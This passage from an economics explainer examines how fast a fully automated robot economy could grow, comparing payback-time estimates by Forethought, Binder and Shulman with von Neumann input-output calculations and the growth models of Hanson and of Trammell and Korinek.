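In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, describes how this could turn into a collapse. In his scenario, the machines' owners already have everything they want, and everyone else has lost the wages they would have spent. Firms respond by cutting production and investment, so output falls even though the economy could produce more than ever. Imas notes that this outcome depends largely on people's preferences. He also cites a model by Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers saving and the capital stock shrinks. That can happen if people save mainly out of wages, but if income moves to owners who save more than workers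 do, saving and the capital stock could grow instead.

Ramsey's original rule leads to a milder version of the objection. His equation ties saving to the gap between a nation's current enjoyment and the highest it can have, so saving falls towards zero as that gap closes. People who save only to consume later would gradually stop investing as they ran out of things to want.

That point seems some way off. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, or about seven years at 2.1 years each. He doesn't count goods that would become affordable for the first time, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. But he is estimating what people would like to have, and Imas's scenario concerns people who can't pay for it. Firms would have no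 reason to build for them unless they own shares in the robots or receive transfers from those who do.

New goods could also keep demand growing among those who can pay. In a 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a Mongolian economist in 1400 predicting that automation would give people all the horses, yogurt and yurts they could use, so they would spend all their money on singers. People instead found other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects this pattern to continue, though he says it could go either way.

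Computing gives mixed evidence. Patel points out that the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, so the price of transistors fell faster than people found uses for them. But he also says that an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, costs more to rent now than three years ago. Imas calls the pace at which people find new uses for computing "the ultimate question" and says economists lack data on how demand responds. The Mongolian example covers six centuries, so it is weak evidence about whether new wants could keep up with a 28-fold increase in ten years.

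Demand comes from investment as well as consumption. In an economy growing at its maximum rate, most sales are of steel, machinery and buildings to firms that use them to make more of the same. A steelworks can expand for years on orders from machine builders, even if households buy no more washing machines than before. But the machine builders' investors still need a reason to keep ordering. If they expect to sell consumer goods eventually, the prospect of weak demand for those goods would discourage them well before the goods exist.

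Governments may want weapons without limit, because the number each needs depends on what its rival has. An arms race could therefore keep factories busy long after consumers had stopped buying more. But the weapons would use up output that could have gone into building robots, and the orders could stop if the rivals made peace or one of them won.

Owners might instead value accumulation for its own sake, a possibility that Patel raises about both humans and AIs. In that case growth speeds up once their consumption stops rising. Suppose that the economy would grow at a rate of 0.6 per year if owners reinvested all net output, but they consume half of it at first and never increase their consumption. After five years the economy is more than ten times as large, and they are reinvesting 95 percent of net output. If owners don't value accumulation, they have no reason to expand the economy once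 they are satisfied with what they consume.

People who want wealth also don't necessarily want factories. If they compete for rank, they can bid up the price of land, paintings or existing companies, which adds nothing to the robot population. A factory whose products nobody wants would have little market value, so building one would be a poor way to get rich. The reply works best for owners who want physical capacity itself, perhaps for security or for a very large project. It is unknown how many owners would want this.

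### Possible and probable growth

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, writes that Binder's analyses "show an industrial explosion is possible, but say very little about its likelihood". Grilo doesn't develop this point, which is correct about the growth calculations because they assume full automation. Someone who thinks full automation by 2050 has a 50 percent chance, and that owners would then be 50 percent likely to reinvest at least half of the output, should put the chance of both at 25 percent. A more accurate calculation of the maximum growth rate wouldn't change that number.

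Binder argues that some country would allow the robots because the profits would be so large and there would be so many places to build. This makes a permanent worldwide ban seem unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the reinvested share, because a country could allow robots and spend nine tenths of their net output on housing, healthcare and leisure. At a maximum growth rate of 0.6 per year, its economy would then double only every 12 years. The competition argument rules this out only where falling behind has consequences serious enough to change what people do.

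In an earlier report, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, called explosive growth, roughly ten times faster than today's, "plausible but far from certain" by 2100. Most economists expect much less from AI, usually a few percentage points of extra growth at best. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, in a well-known estimate, predicts that AI will add about 1 percent to US GDP over ten years. Binder objects that this essentially assumes AI stays at its 2023 capabilities, in which case the estimate doesn't apply to a fully automated economy.

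Other sceptics rely on history. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, the economist Matt Clancy grants that AI could be transformative but points out that earlier transformative technologies arrived without explosive growth. He accepts that growth has sometimes accelerated and reached double digits in some countries, so he sees some chance of it happening again. The historical record is good evidence about technologies that left people doing much of the work, but it is less informative about machines that could replace them entirely, because no such machines have existed.

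Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti argue that partial automation may raise output less than expected because tasks depend on one another, so the slowest-improving tasks limit total output however productive the rest become. In their account of past growth, productivity would have risen far more slowly if the set of automated tasks had stopped expanding.

Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks could take over the remaining ones. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That is 4.3 doublings, or about nine years at 2.1 years each, and he expects machines to have learned the last tasks by then. His figure assumes that the remaining tasks take up a twentieth of all human work and that anyone can learn to do them. If only a few specialists could, growth would slow much sooner.

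## Payback time and why it is shorter than the doubling time

The simplest estimate of how fast robots could multiply starts from the payback time of a single robot, which is its cost divided by its yearly earnings after power and repairs. If the owner spends all of those earnings on more robots, a payback time of P years allows a yearly growth rate of 1/P, minus the share of robots that wears out each year.

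Ignoring wear, the population doubles in 0.69P if the owner pools the robots' earnings and buys new ones continuously. If the owner waits until each robot has repaid its full cost before buying another, the population doubles only every P. The lunar factory was slowed in the same way, taking a year instead of eight months when each copy had to be complete before it started work. Pooling removes most of the difference even in a small fleet. Ten robots become 20 in 0.72P, while a single robot needs all of P to become two.

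By this arithmetic, the doubling time can't be longer than the payback time unless robots wear out quickly. But most published estimates put a robot's payback time at weeks or months and the doubling time at about a year or more. The doubling time is longer because a robot's price leaves out most of the things that have to double along with the robots.

### A robot that repays its cost in five months

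Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought apply the method to an imaginary case where humanoid robots appear tomorrow. The robots cost as much as today's and can do any physical task a person can, and AI systems direct them with the skill of the best human workers. A US labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot can work day and night, so it produces three times as much, and they double that because a very good worker produces about twice as much as a typical one. The robot's work is therefore worth $240,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a humanoid now costs between $30,000 and $150,000. At $100,000, the payback time is five months.

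The estimate also uses the five-month payback time as the doubling time. This is slightly cautious, because continuous reinvestment would shorten the doubling time to three and a half months. The uncertainty about price matters more. Across the estimated price range, the payback time varies from six weeks to seven and a half months.

Forethought considers even five months too short, mainly because of the factories. The $100,000 price includes only a modest charge for the factory that makes the robot, since the manufacturer spreads the factory's construction cost over perhaps ten years of production. A population that doubles in one year needs a second set of factories within that year, so it incurs ten years of factory charges in one. The factory part of the price therefore rises by a factor of ten years divided by the doubling time. This overstates the cost somewhat, because the old factories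 keep making robots too.

How much difference this makes depends on what share of the price pays for factories and their machines, which the researchers don't give. The table applies their rule to a robot that costs $100,000 and earns $240,000 a year.

| Share of the robot's price that pays for factories | Time to repay the robot and its share of new factories | The same, if AI halves every cost |
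|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| 10% | 10 months | 7 months |
| 20% | 13 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 19 months | 13 months |
| 100% | 24 months | 17 months |

If factories account for half the price, for example, the owner has to pay $50,000 for everything else and about $320,000 for new factories. The robot takes 19 months to earn that much.

Building factories faster also costs more. A new factory usually takes one to two years to build, and Forethought argues that a five-month doubling would require builders to work 50 times faster, finishing a factory in a week or two. That seems stricter than necessary, since a factory built in two months would leave three months for making robots, but even two months is a sixth or less of the usual time. Forethought thinks both problems largely disappear at a doubling time of about two years, so it raises its estimate from five months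 to between one and two years.

The researchers then shorten the doubling time again, halving it to about a year or less. They reason that if half the cost of a robot is now pay for human thinking, such as design and management, cheap AI could halve the cost. This shortens the doubling time too much, because a faster doubling increases the factory charge again. In the table, halving every cost shortens the doubling time from 19 months to 13, not to nine or ten. The researchers give this method less weight than their other one, which starts from the factories.

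### Comparing a factory's output with its cost

US manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and produced $2.6 trillion of value added, which is their sales minus the cost of the materials and services they bought. At that rate, they would take just over two years to produce the value of their own capital. Forethought uses this as the doubling time before adjustments. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time would be 17 months, or 22 months if a tenth of the capital wore out each year.

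Two of the adjustments roughly cancel. Human labour makes up about half the cost of producing capital, and robots would not be free either, so less output would be available for growth than the figures suggest. But robots could also run the factories at night, which would raise output, and the researchers expect this effect to be larger. They also allow for the time it takes to build a complex factory, but consider this a small correction because ambitious companies have built some in less than a year.

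The biggest adjustment is for better management. The researchers estimate that AI direction could make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, mostly by bringing average workers and firms closer to the best. They doubt that the doubling time would fall by the full combined factor of six, because new factories are hard to build quickly. They instead divide it by two to four, which shortens it from two years to a year or less.

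Without that gain, the estimate would stay at about two years. The evidence for the gain comes from differences between firms, some of which reflect better equipment that AI advice could not supply immediately. The comparison also covers all of manufacturing, including food and medicines, but leaves out the mines, power stations and builders that a growing robot industry would need. It is a useful but rough check on the five-month figure. It is not independent of Binder's work, because Forethought credits him and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the approach.

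The note contains some mistakes that could confuse anyone checking these numbers. Both printed formulas are inverted. They divide yearly value by cost, which gives a growth rate instead of a doubling time. The manufacturing figures are also in billions instead of trillions, but this doesn't change their ratio.

The conclusions also differ. The main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", and the summary Forethought added for the online forum LessWrong gives about one year. But the appendix ends with "a few years", just after an argument that real conditions would favour the shorter end of its range. A year is the better reading, since both calculations arrive at it and a later calculation in the same note starts from it.

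The longer figure fits the researchers' historical examples better. The numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. The comparison is loose, because each industry was small, could draw machinery and materials from a much larger economy, and depended on human workers.

### Why a six-week payback doesn't mean a six-week doubling

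The robot in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* pays for itself even faster, in six weeks. Binder values its work at $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, or about $260,000, and assumes a price of $30,000. The gap between six weeks and five months comes almost entirely from the price. Binder thinks humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but he expects mass production to make them much cheaper, as it did for cars, which use similar materials. Tesla's target for its own humanoid is below $20,000.

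Binder's calculation for the full supply chain gives a doubling time of about a year. If the payback rule described the whole economy, a payback time of six weeks would mean a doubling time of only about four weeks.

Both figures can be right. Suppose a $30,000 robot works in a machine shop with $400,000 of machine tools, buildings and power equipment, and together they produce $430,000 of goods a year after paying for materials. Without a robot the machines would stand idle, so a shop owner would pay $260,000 a year for one. At that rate, the robot alone repays its cost in six weeks. But a second robot needs a second shop to be equally useful, and a robot and shop together take a year to repay their $430,000 cost. With continuous reinvestment, the number of complete shops doubles in 8.3 months.

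Because the robot makes up only 7 percent of the cost, its price has little effect on growth. If robots were free, the shops would double in 7.7 months instead of 8.3. If robots cost ten times as much, the doubling time would be 13.5 months, even though a robot's own payback time would rise from six weeks to more than a year.

Binder also finds that, with factories running around the clock, making labour free would raise the growth rate in his model only from 0.79 to 0.85 per year, cutting the doubling time from 10.5 months to just under ten. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing human labour took ten times as much computing, the doubling time would be 18 months. Robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4 percent of output in his fastest-growing economy, compared with 19.5 percent for construction and 17.1 percent for machinery.

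A robot's payback time is better evidence about whether firms would want robots than about how fast robots could multiply. An investment that repays its cost in six weeks would attract enormous amounts of money, but a shortage of machine shops would then limit how fast firms could build more robots.

### Falling revenue per robot

The payback method also assumes that the billionth robot earns as much as the first. Later robots would probably earn less, because the first ones would be used where labour is most valuable. A billion robots earning $240,000 each would bring in $240 trillion a year, about twice the world's total income today.

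The payback time in the table starts at five months. Revenue per robot is assumed to fall by a fixed percentage each time the population doubles, while the price of a robot stays the same.

| Fall in revenue per robot at each doubling | Payback time after ten doublings | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 2.9 years |
| 10% | 14 months | 5.1 years |
| 20% | 3.9 years | 10.8 years |
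| 30% | 14.8 years | 27.9 years |

If earnings per robot fall 20 percent at each doubling, then after ten doublings each robot earns only 11 percent of what it did at first, and the payback time has grown from five months to nearly four years.

A standard economic model gives about this figure when capital receives a third of all income and the stock of factories and machines stays the same. Doubling the amount of labour then lowers the pay for each unit of labour by about 20 percent. Doubling the number of robots would lower pay much less while robots did only a small part of the world's work. If one robot replaces six ordinary workers, as Forethought assumes, a million robots do the work of six million people. The world has more than three billion workers, so the robots would need about nine doublings to match them. Pay could still collapse much earlier in particular jobs, such as warehouse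 work, if robots were concentrated in them.

If the price of robots also dropped by 20 percent at each doubling, that would offset the fall and keep the payback time at five months. How fast costs would fall depends on how much manufacturers learn as they expand.

Building more factories would also limit the fall in revenue per robot. In the machine-shop example, a second robot in the same shop would earn very little because the first already keeps the machines busy, but in a new shop it could earn as much as the first. The owner can therefore pay for new shops or accept lower revenue per robot. An estimate that already includes the cost of new factories shouldn't also subtract the whole fall in revenue, because that would count much of that cost twice. Even with new factories, revenue per robot would still fall somewhat if customers ran out of things to want or if land and ores became scarce.

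### Shulman's case for doublings within months

Shulman expects faster growth than either Forethought or Binder calculates, although he begins with the same payback arithmetic. An H100 chip costs about $30,000 and, by his estimate, can do about as many calculations per second as a human brain. He told 80,000 Hours that if AI software could use the chip to do work that earns skilled people $100 an hour, it would repay its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous use. He told Patel that a $50,000 robot doing a few hundred thousand dollars of factory work a year would repay its price in "some months".

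Patel objected that this was only the financial return. Shulman agreed that the physical return would differ, and made the tenfold adjustment for factories that Forethought later used. He differs from Forethought mainly in how much he expects AI to save. He thinks mass production, better designs and no longer paying for human expertise could reduce costs tenfold or more, enough to cancel the extra cost of the factories.

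That difference has a large effect on the result. We again assume that half the price of Forethought's robot pays for factories. The robot and its share of new factories then take 13 months to repay their cost if AI halves all costs, but less than six months if AI cuts them tenfold. Shulman gives reasons to expect large savings, but little evidence that they would be tenfold or come quickly. One of his examples, the price of solar panels, fell by much more than tenfold, from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to around $1, but this took some 70 years.

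He also points to living things, which show how quickly physical systems can copy themselves. Some cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, can double in half a day under ideal conditions. Duckweed takes a couple of days, and fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in weeks. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, replied that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly, so an industry that makes computer chips might need years to double.

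Shulman accepted that the trend is real but said much of it comes from the difficulty of finding food. Farm chickens with unlimited feed grow far larger in six weeks than wild adults. Humans are slow partly because every child must learn from scratch, whereas a trained AI can run on a new computer as soon as someone copies it there. These answers explain part of the trend, but they don't show that an industrial system could double as quickly as a chicken grows, because a chicken builds itself from feed that already contains complex nutrients, while a factory needs parts from hundreds of other factories.

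Wiblin raised the case of chip plants because they take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and $100 billion of plant and equipment. To recover that $100 billion in one year, on top of its other costs, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much. An H100 whose price rose in the same proportion would still repay its cost in a month. Shulman concludes that chip buyers could pay enough for factory owners to recover their money very quickly. This is a good argument that the money would be available, but it doesn't show that anyone could finish a chip plant in a few months.

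He told 80,000 Hours that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes TSMC's most advanced chip-printing machines, expand much more slowly than is physically possible because they worry that demand will fall after they have built a plant, and because they need time to find and train engineers. With AI, skilled engineers would be plentiful and demand much more certain. He added that some makers of complex products have grown by 30 to 50 percent a year for many years. This shows that rapid expansion is possible, but a company growing at those rates still takes 1.7 to 2.6 years to double in size.

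Patel questioned whether current robots are dexterous enough for the work. Shulman conceded that robot hands are expensive and scarce, but blamed this partly on small production runs, which he expects to grow once good control software exists. Until then, people could provide the hands while AI directed them through a phone and headset. He thinks robots would outproduce human hands in less than a year, after which the robot industry could double within months.

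Some steps, such as growing a crystal or cooling metal, might also take a fixed time however much money and labour were available. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he accepts this possibility in principle but hasn't found a good example that would hold back robot production. Wiblin suggested that manufacturers could often grow more crystals at once or use another material. Growing more at once raises output, but each crystal still takes just as long, so it doesn't shorten the delay before a new factory can open.

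Shulman argued in the same interview that anyone defending a doubling time of one, two or four years would have to claim that robot and solar manufacturing are already close to their limits. That claim is hard to defend if the doubling time in question is the one growth eventually reaches, but the first doublings could take that long even if manufacturing is far from its limits. Binder gets a doubling time of about a year by assuming that production methods stay as they are, and Shulman said that doubling everything in a year would raise capital costs about tenfold before any savings. Both could be right if early doublings take a year or more and later ones take months. How soon doubling times fell to months would depend on how fast AI reduced the cost of factories and machinery, since robots are a small part of the total.

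## How fast a whole supply chain can grow together

A payback estimate that counts the machine shop along with the robot is closer to the real doubling time, but it still leaves out the shop's electricity supply. Twice as many shops need twice as much electricity, and new power stations take steel and concrete, which take electricity to make. Input-output analysis adds up these circular needs. Statisticians record what each industry buys from every other, and economists use the records to calculate how fast all the industries could grow together.

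The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could remobilise for war.

The growth calculation comes from von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), a translation of a paper he published in German in 1937. Von Neumann observed that industries make goods mainly from one another's products, sometimes in circles. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which all industries in such an economy can grow together when they reinvest all their output.

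### An economy of machines and electricity

Suppose an economy makes only machinery and electricity. Robots do all the work, nothing wears out, and all new machinery goes back into production.

- To make one unit of machinery a year, a workshop needs 0.5 units of installed machinery and 0.2 units of electricity a year.
- To make one unit of electricity a year, a power plant needs 2 units of installed machinery.

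Making one more unit of machinery a year takes 0.5 units of new machinery in the workshops. It also takes 0.2 units of extra electricity, which requires 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units of new machinery in the power plants, for a total of 0.9 units. Each new unit of machinery can therefore raise yearly production by 1/0.9 = 1.11 units, so production grows at a rate of 1.11 per year and doubles in 7.5 months. Power plants receive 0.4/0.9 = 44 percent of the new machinery.

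Nearly half of the capital needed to make machines is outside the workshops. Counting only the workshops would therefore overestimate growth, giving a rate of 1/0.5 = 2 per year and a doubling time of about four months.

If power plants needed twice as much machinery, the total would be 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 units. Growth would fall by less than a third, to 0.77 per year, because the workshops' own needs wouldn't change. The doubling time would rise to 11 months. This assumes the owners raise the power plants' share of new machinery from 44 to 62 percent. If they kept it at 44 percent, the workshops would run short of electricity and growth would settle at 0.56 per year.

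Longer chains work the same way. Suppose the original power plants also burn half a unit of fuel for each unit of electricity, and mining one unit of fuel a year takes one unit of machinery. Each unit of machinery then requires another 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 units of capital, and growth falls from 1.11 to 1.0, even though the workshops never buy fuel.

Circular needs slightly raise the amount of capital needed. If the power plants use a tenth of their own electricity, they have to generate 0.222 units to deliver 0.2. Without the fuel mine, the total capital requirement is then 0.944 units, and growth is 1.06.

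### The equation for many industries

With hundreds of industries, nobody could trace every chain by hand. Economists write the same bookkeeping as a matrix equation:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

- x lists the yearly output of every industry.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, so Ix is total output.
- A holds the current inputs, which are the goods each industry uses up per unit of output. The steel in a car and the electricity that smelts the steel both belong here.
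- D holds depreciation, which is the equipment and buildings each industry has to replace every year per unit of output.
- B holds the capital requirements, which are the equipment and buildings each industry needs to have in place per unit of yearly output.
- g is the growth rate, which is the same for every industry.

The left side is what remains of output after industries use up their current inputs and replace worn-out capital. The right side is the new capital they need to grow at the rate g. The two sides are equal when everything left over becomes new capital and no industry has too much or too little. Economists call this the balanced path.

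Each row of the equation covers one good. In the two-industry example, if M is machinery output and E is electricity output, the machinery row is M = g(0.5M + 2E) and the electricity row is E = 0.2M. Combining the rows gives 1 = 0.9g, as before. For a large economy, a computer searches for the solution in which no industry has negative output. That solution gives the growth rate and the proportions in which industries have to produce to achieve it.

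Depreciation needs its own matrix because different kinds of capital wear out at different speeds. If 10 percent of all machinery in the example wore out each year, growth would fall by exactly 0.1, from 1.11 to 1.01. If 20 percent of workshop machinery but only 3 percent of power-plant machinery wore out each year, growth would be 0.99.

### The growth rate of the US supply chain

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, by Binder, applies this equation to the United States. The current inputs come from government tables for 2017 that cover 398 industries, such as light trucks and electronic computers. The capital requirements come from official estimates of the equipment and buildings that industries own. Binder adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power plants, which private industry uses but doesn't own, for a total of about $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20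 percent of its value each year, and buildings 2 to 4 percent.

With free labour and today's working hours, the growth rate is 0.61 per year. Binder then adds the cost of replacing workers by including robots and computing as two more industries. A $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces about four people who each cost $70,000 a year, so replacing each dollar of yearly pay for physical work takes about 10 cents' worth of robots. Robot production uses a mix of the inputs for machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, in factories that resemble car plants.

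Every job, physical or not, also requires computing. An AI server, with its share of a data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers, so replacing each dollar of yearly pay takes about 5 cents' worth of data centre. Separate firms own the data centres and sell computing to everyone else. The 9 May 2026 revision uses more realistic figures for robots and computing than the original, and its growth rates are moderately lower.

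Growth also depends on how many hours a week the machines run. A machine that runs twice as long makes twice as much, so each unit of output needs half as much capital. The current inputs stay the same, because a ton of steel takes as much ore at night as during the day. Binder compares four levels of use:

- Current: machines run as much as they do now.
- Full production: no machine stands idle during existing shifts.
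- Emergency: plants operate day and night, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.
- Round the clock: every machine runs all 168 hours of the week without stopping.

The table shows how the yearly growth rate changes as he adds each cost.

| | Current | Full production | Emergency | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
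| Plus robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Plus construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with all costs | 18 months | 15 months | 14 months | 9 months |

For mining and energy, he doubles the capital that extraction needs. He assumes equipment takes an average of one month to become useful and buildings six months. He expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, with a doubling time of 9 to 14 months if it consumes nothing.

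Longer hours matter more than any of the costs in the table. Most of the possible gain is outside the power industry, whose plants already run for about 140 hours a week. Construction crews work about 40, so their equipment could run four times as long. But the right-hand column allows no time for repairs, and the calculation assumes that machines wear out equally fast however many hours they run. Binder estimates that if wear rose in proportion to use, growth would be about 0.09 lower with round-the-clock operation and 0.025 lower at emergency hours.

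The growth rates apply only once the economy consists mostly of heavy industry. Machinery's share of output would be 16 times what it is today, primary metals' share 11 times and construction's share four times. Data centres would account for 0.5 percent of output.

### If AI workers cost ten times as much

Robots and computing reduce growth only slightly in the table, but their costs are the table's least certain numbers. Binder's tenfold increase in both costs lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.46 at emergency hours, not counting the mining costs and delays. Around the clock, growth falls from 1.26 to 0.69. At today's hours, it falls to 0.33, so the economy doubles in just over two years.

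The two-industry example helps explain these numbers. Each extra unit of yearly production there took 0.9 units of capital, which is one divided by the growth rate. By the same conversion, growth of 0.85 with free labour means that an extra dollar of yearly output takes roughly $1.18 of capital. Growth of 0.79 means it takes $1.27, so robots and computing add about 9 cents. Ten times as much robot and computing capital would add about 90 cents, bringing the total to about $2.10 and the growth rate to 0.48, close to Binder's 0.46.

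Costs could be more than ten times those in the central case, because Binder's computing cost relies on the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing would match a human brain, and Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost a hundred times as much as in the central case, they would add about $9 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and the economy would take about seven years to double. Binder regards the central computing figure as a loose upper limit on what AI should need, because software designed for one task can use much less computing than a brain. He also notes that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability is falling rapidly. Costs a hundred times higher would therefore probably not last long, but they could make the first robots too expensive for most work.

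### Results for other countries

Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using 2018 data and today's hours. He leaves out the results for Ireland and Britain. Ireland's growth rate of 1.14 is too high because multinational companies report profits there that they earn elsewhere, which inflates output relative to the country's factories. Britain's rate of 0.92 appears to come from faulty capital data.

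The other 16 countries average 0.54, a doubling time of 15 months. Germany is the slowest at 0.39 (21 months) and France the fastest at 0.68 (12 months). The international tables have only 45 industries, which seems to lower the results, since they give 0.54 for the United States while the detailed tables give 0.61. A similar correction would bring the typical country close to 0.6.

This is good evidence that US industry isn't unusually well suited to reproducing itself. It is weaker evidence that 0.6 is right, because the estimates for all the countries rest on the same assumptions. German and French factories use much the same machines, so some of the gap between the two countries probably comes from how their statisticians value capital. If so, the US figure could contain an error of similar size. Binder also says that he wrote the appendices, which include the country comparison, with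 heavy help from AI and that they are less polished than the main text. China, the largest manufacturer, isn't among the 18 countries.

### Fixed recipes

Binder's calculation gives each industry one fixed recipe, but real firms change their methods when an input becomes expensive. Suppose the workshops in the two-industry example could use a process that takes 0.6 units of machinery instead of 0.5 but only 0.05 units of electricity. They would need more machinery, but the saving in power plants would be larger. The total capital requirement would fall from 0.9 to 0.6 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.7, and growth would rise from 1.11 to 1.43. Von Neumann's own model included such a choice of methods.

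Fixed recipes tend to make growth look slower than it would be. Binder says that the 2017 production methods suit human workers at human wages, and that letting the methods change would speed up growth considerably. Fixed recipes also leave out the savings from producing in larger quantities. However, they ignore depletion too, which makes growth look faster than it would be, since copper takes more inputs to produce as miners use up the best ore.

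Leontief's steel forecast suggests that recipes can stay stable enough to make useful predictions five years ahead. But reaching Binder's fastest-growing economy would require machinery's share of output to grow sixteenfold, which did not happen in those five years. The tables are also nine years old, because they take years to compile and no newer set is available. They predate the boom in AI data centres, so Binder starts from the 2017 recipe for ordinary data processing and raises electricity from 0.8 to 3.8 percent of revenue.

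### Dollars in place of tons

A growth calculation needs physical quantities such as tons of steel. The tables record dollars, but a dollar's worth of steel at 2017 prices is a fixed quantity of steel, and the size of the unit doesn't affect the growth rate. In the two-industry example, suppose we measure electricity in units half as large. One unit of machinery now needs 0.4 units of electricity instead of 0.2, but each of those units needs 1 unit of installed machinery instead of 2. The power plants still need 0.4 units of machinery, and growth is still 1.11. If steel later became a hundred times cheaper, the physical recipe and the growth rate would also stay the same.

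Measuring purchases in dollars is misleading when a dollar buys different things for different buyers. A toolmaker may pay much more per ton of steel than a can maker because it buys a special steel that needs a more elaborate mill, but the tables treat both purchases as the same product.

A more serious problem is that Binder values capital using official figures that subtract depreciation. A ten-year-old press may have lost half its value because it has fewer years left, yet still stamp as many panels as a new one. Output per dollar of recorded value then overstates how much a dollar of new equipment can produce. If all the machinery in the two-industry example were like this, the true capital requirement would be 1.8 units and growth would be 0.56 instead of 1.11. Slower depreciation would offset part of this, because most machines in a fast-growing economy are new and few need replacing.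 The error is small if machines become less productive as they lose value, and large if they work equally well until they break.

### Parts hidden inside broad industries

Even 398 industries are too few to show every important part. The capital data cover only about 70 industry groups. Binder gives each detailed industry its group's ratio of capital to output, so chip plants get the same ratio as makers of other electronics.

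Suppose nine tenths of the components industry makes simple housings, which need $0.50 of capital per dollar of yearly output, and one tenth makes chips, which need $5. The industry average is $0.95. If robot makers spend half of their components budget on chips, the components they buy need $2.75 of capital per dollar of yearly output. The table would understate that figure by almost two thirds.

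Averaging across the products in an industry can also make growth look slower. The US result fell from 0.61 to 0.54 with 45 industries because broad groups combine products that need little capital with products that need a lot, and the calculation can no longer favour those that need less. The average effect of grouping is therefore moderate, but a particular part could still be much harder to expand than its industry, and neither table would show it.

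Imports raise a similar issue because the tables show that a US factory bought a foreign component, but not what the foreign supplier needed to make it. Binder treats the economy as closed, which in effect assumes that foreign suppliers use American methods. The results for other countries suggest that this is a tolerable approximation for most goods.

### Hanson's growth model

Economists had already reached similar growth rates with much simpler models, which combine all machines into one or two kinds of capital. Hanson divides the inputs to production into labour, computers and all other capital. In his model, output rises by 0.25 percent for a 1 percent increase in labour, 0.02 percent for a 1 percent increase in computers, and 0.5 percent for a 1 percent increase in other capital. He assumes that general technology improves by 1 percent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 percent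 a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of decline of 34.7 percent a year.

When machines replace people, computers take over labour's 0.25, so their own number rises from 0.02 to 0.27. Growth is then

g = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.45 per year,

a doubling time of 18 months. Before automation, the same calculation has 0.021 on top, including a small contribution from human population growth, and 0.48 below. This gives growth of 4.3 percent. Automation therefore makes the top about five times larger, because so much more of the economy benefits from falling computer prices. It also halves the bottom, because more of what the economy needs is now something it can build.

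The result is sensitive to the sizes of the three effects. When Hanson raises all three by a fifth and lowers general progress to keep growth before automation the same, the doubling time after automation falls below six months. He calls his original values conservative. They add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output only 1.7-fold. He also assumes that capital never wears out and that new capital is useful immediately, which both raise his growth estimate.

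Hanson and Binder arrive at similar doubling times for different reasons. In Binder's model, doubling every input doubles output, so growth needs no new technology. Hanson's model has diminishing returns to added inputs and relies on computers becoming cheaper. The two estimates therefore don't confirm each other, though the fact that neither depends on the other's assumptions is reassuring.

### Trammell and Korinek's models

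The simplest model that Trammell and Korinek describe is close to Binder's. Capital grows at the rate

g = sA − d,

where s is the reinvested share of output, d is depreciation, and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. (This A is a single number, unlike the matrix of current inputs.) The example of $1,000 of capital followed the same formula, with A equal to 1.

Trammell and Korinek don't estimate A. The 2023 version of their paper takes its growth rates, 4.3 percent before automation and 45 percent after, from Hanson. Binder lists both Hanson and their paper among the estimates in line with his own, so he counts one number twice. His input-output calculation does provide a value for A.

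A model by the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray separates making robots from making everything else. If robots can replace people everywhere except in robot-making, output rises to a higher ceiling and stops there, because the supply of robots still depends on the number of human workers. Growth continues only if robots also help to make robots and, given plenty of capital, the work of one robot produces more than one robot. Binder's calculation assumes that robots can help make robots at the costs he states.

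Binder's model has no fixed supply of land, while Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other natural resources receive 5 percent of income and capital receives 95 percent. In the long run, this economy grows at 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with about 1.5 times when capital's share is a third. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, the economy grows 20 percent a year and doubles every three and a half years.

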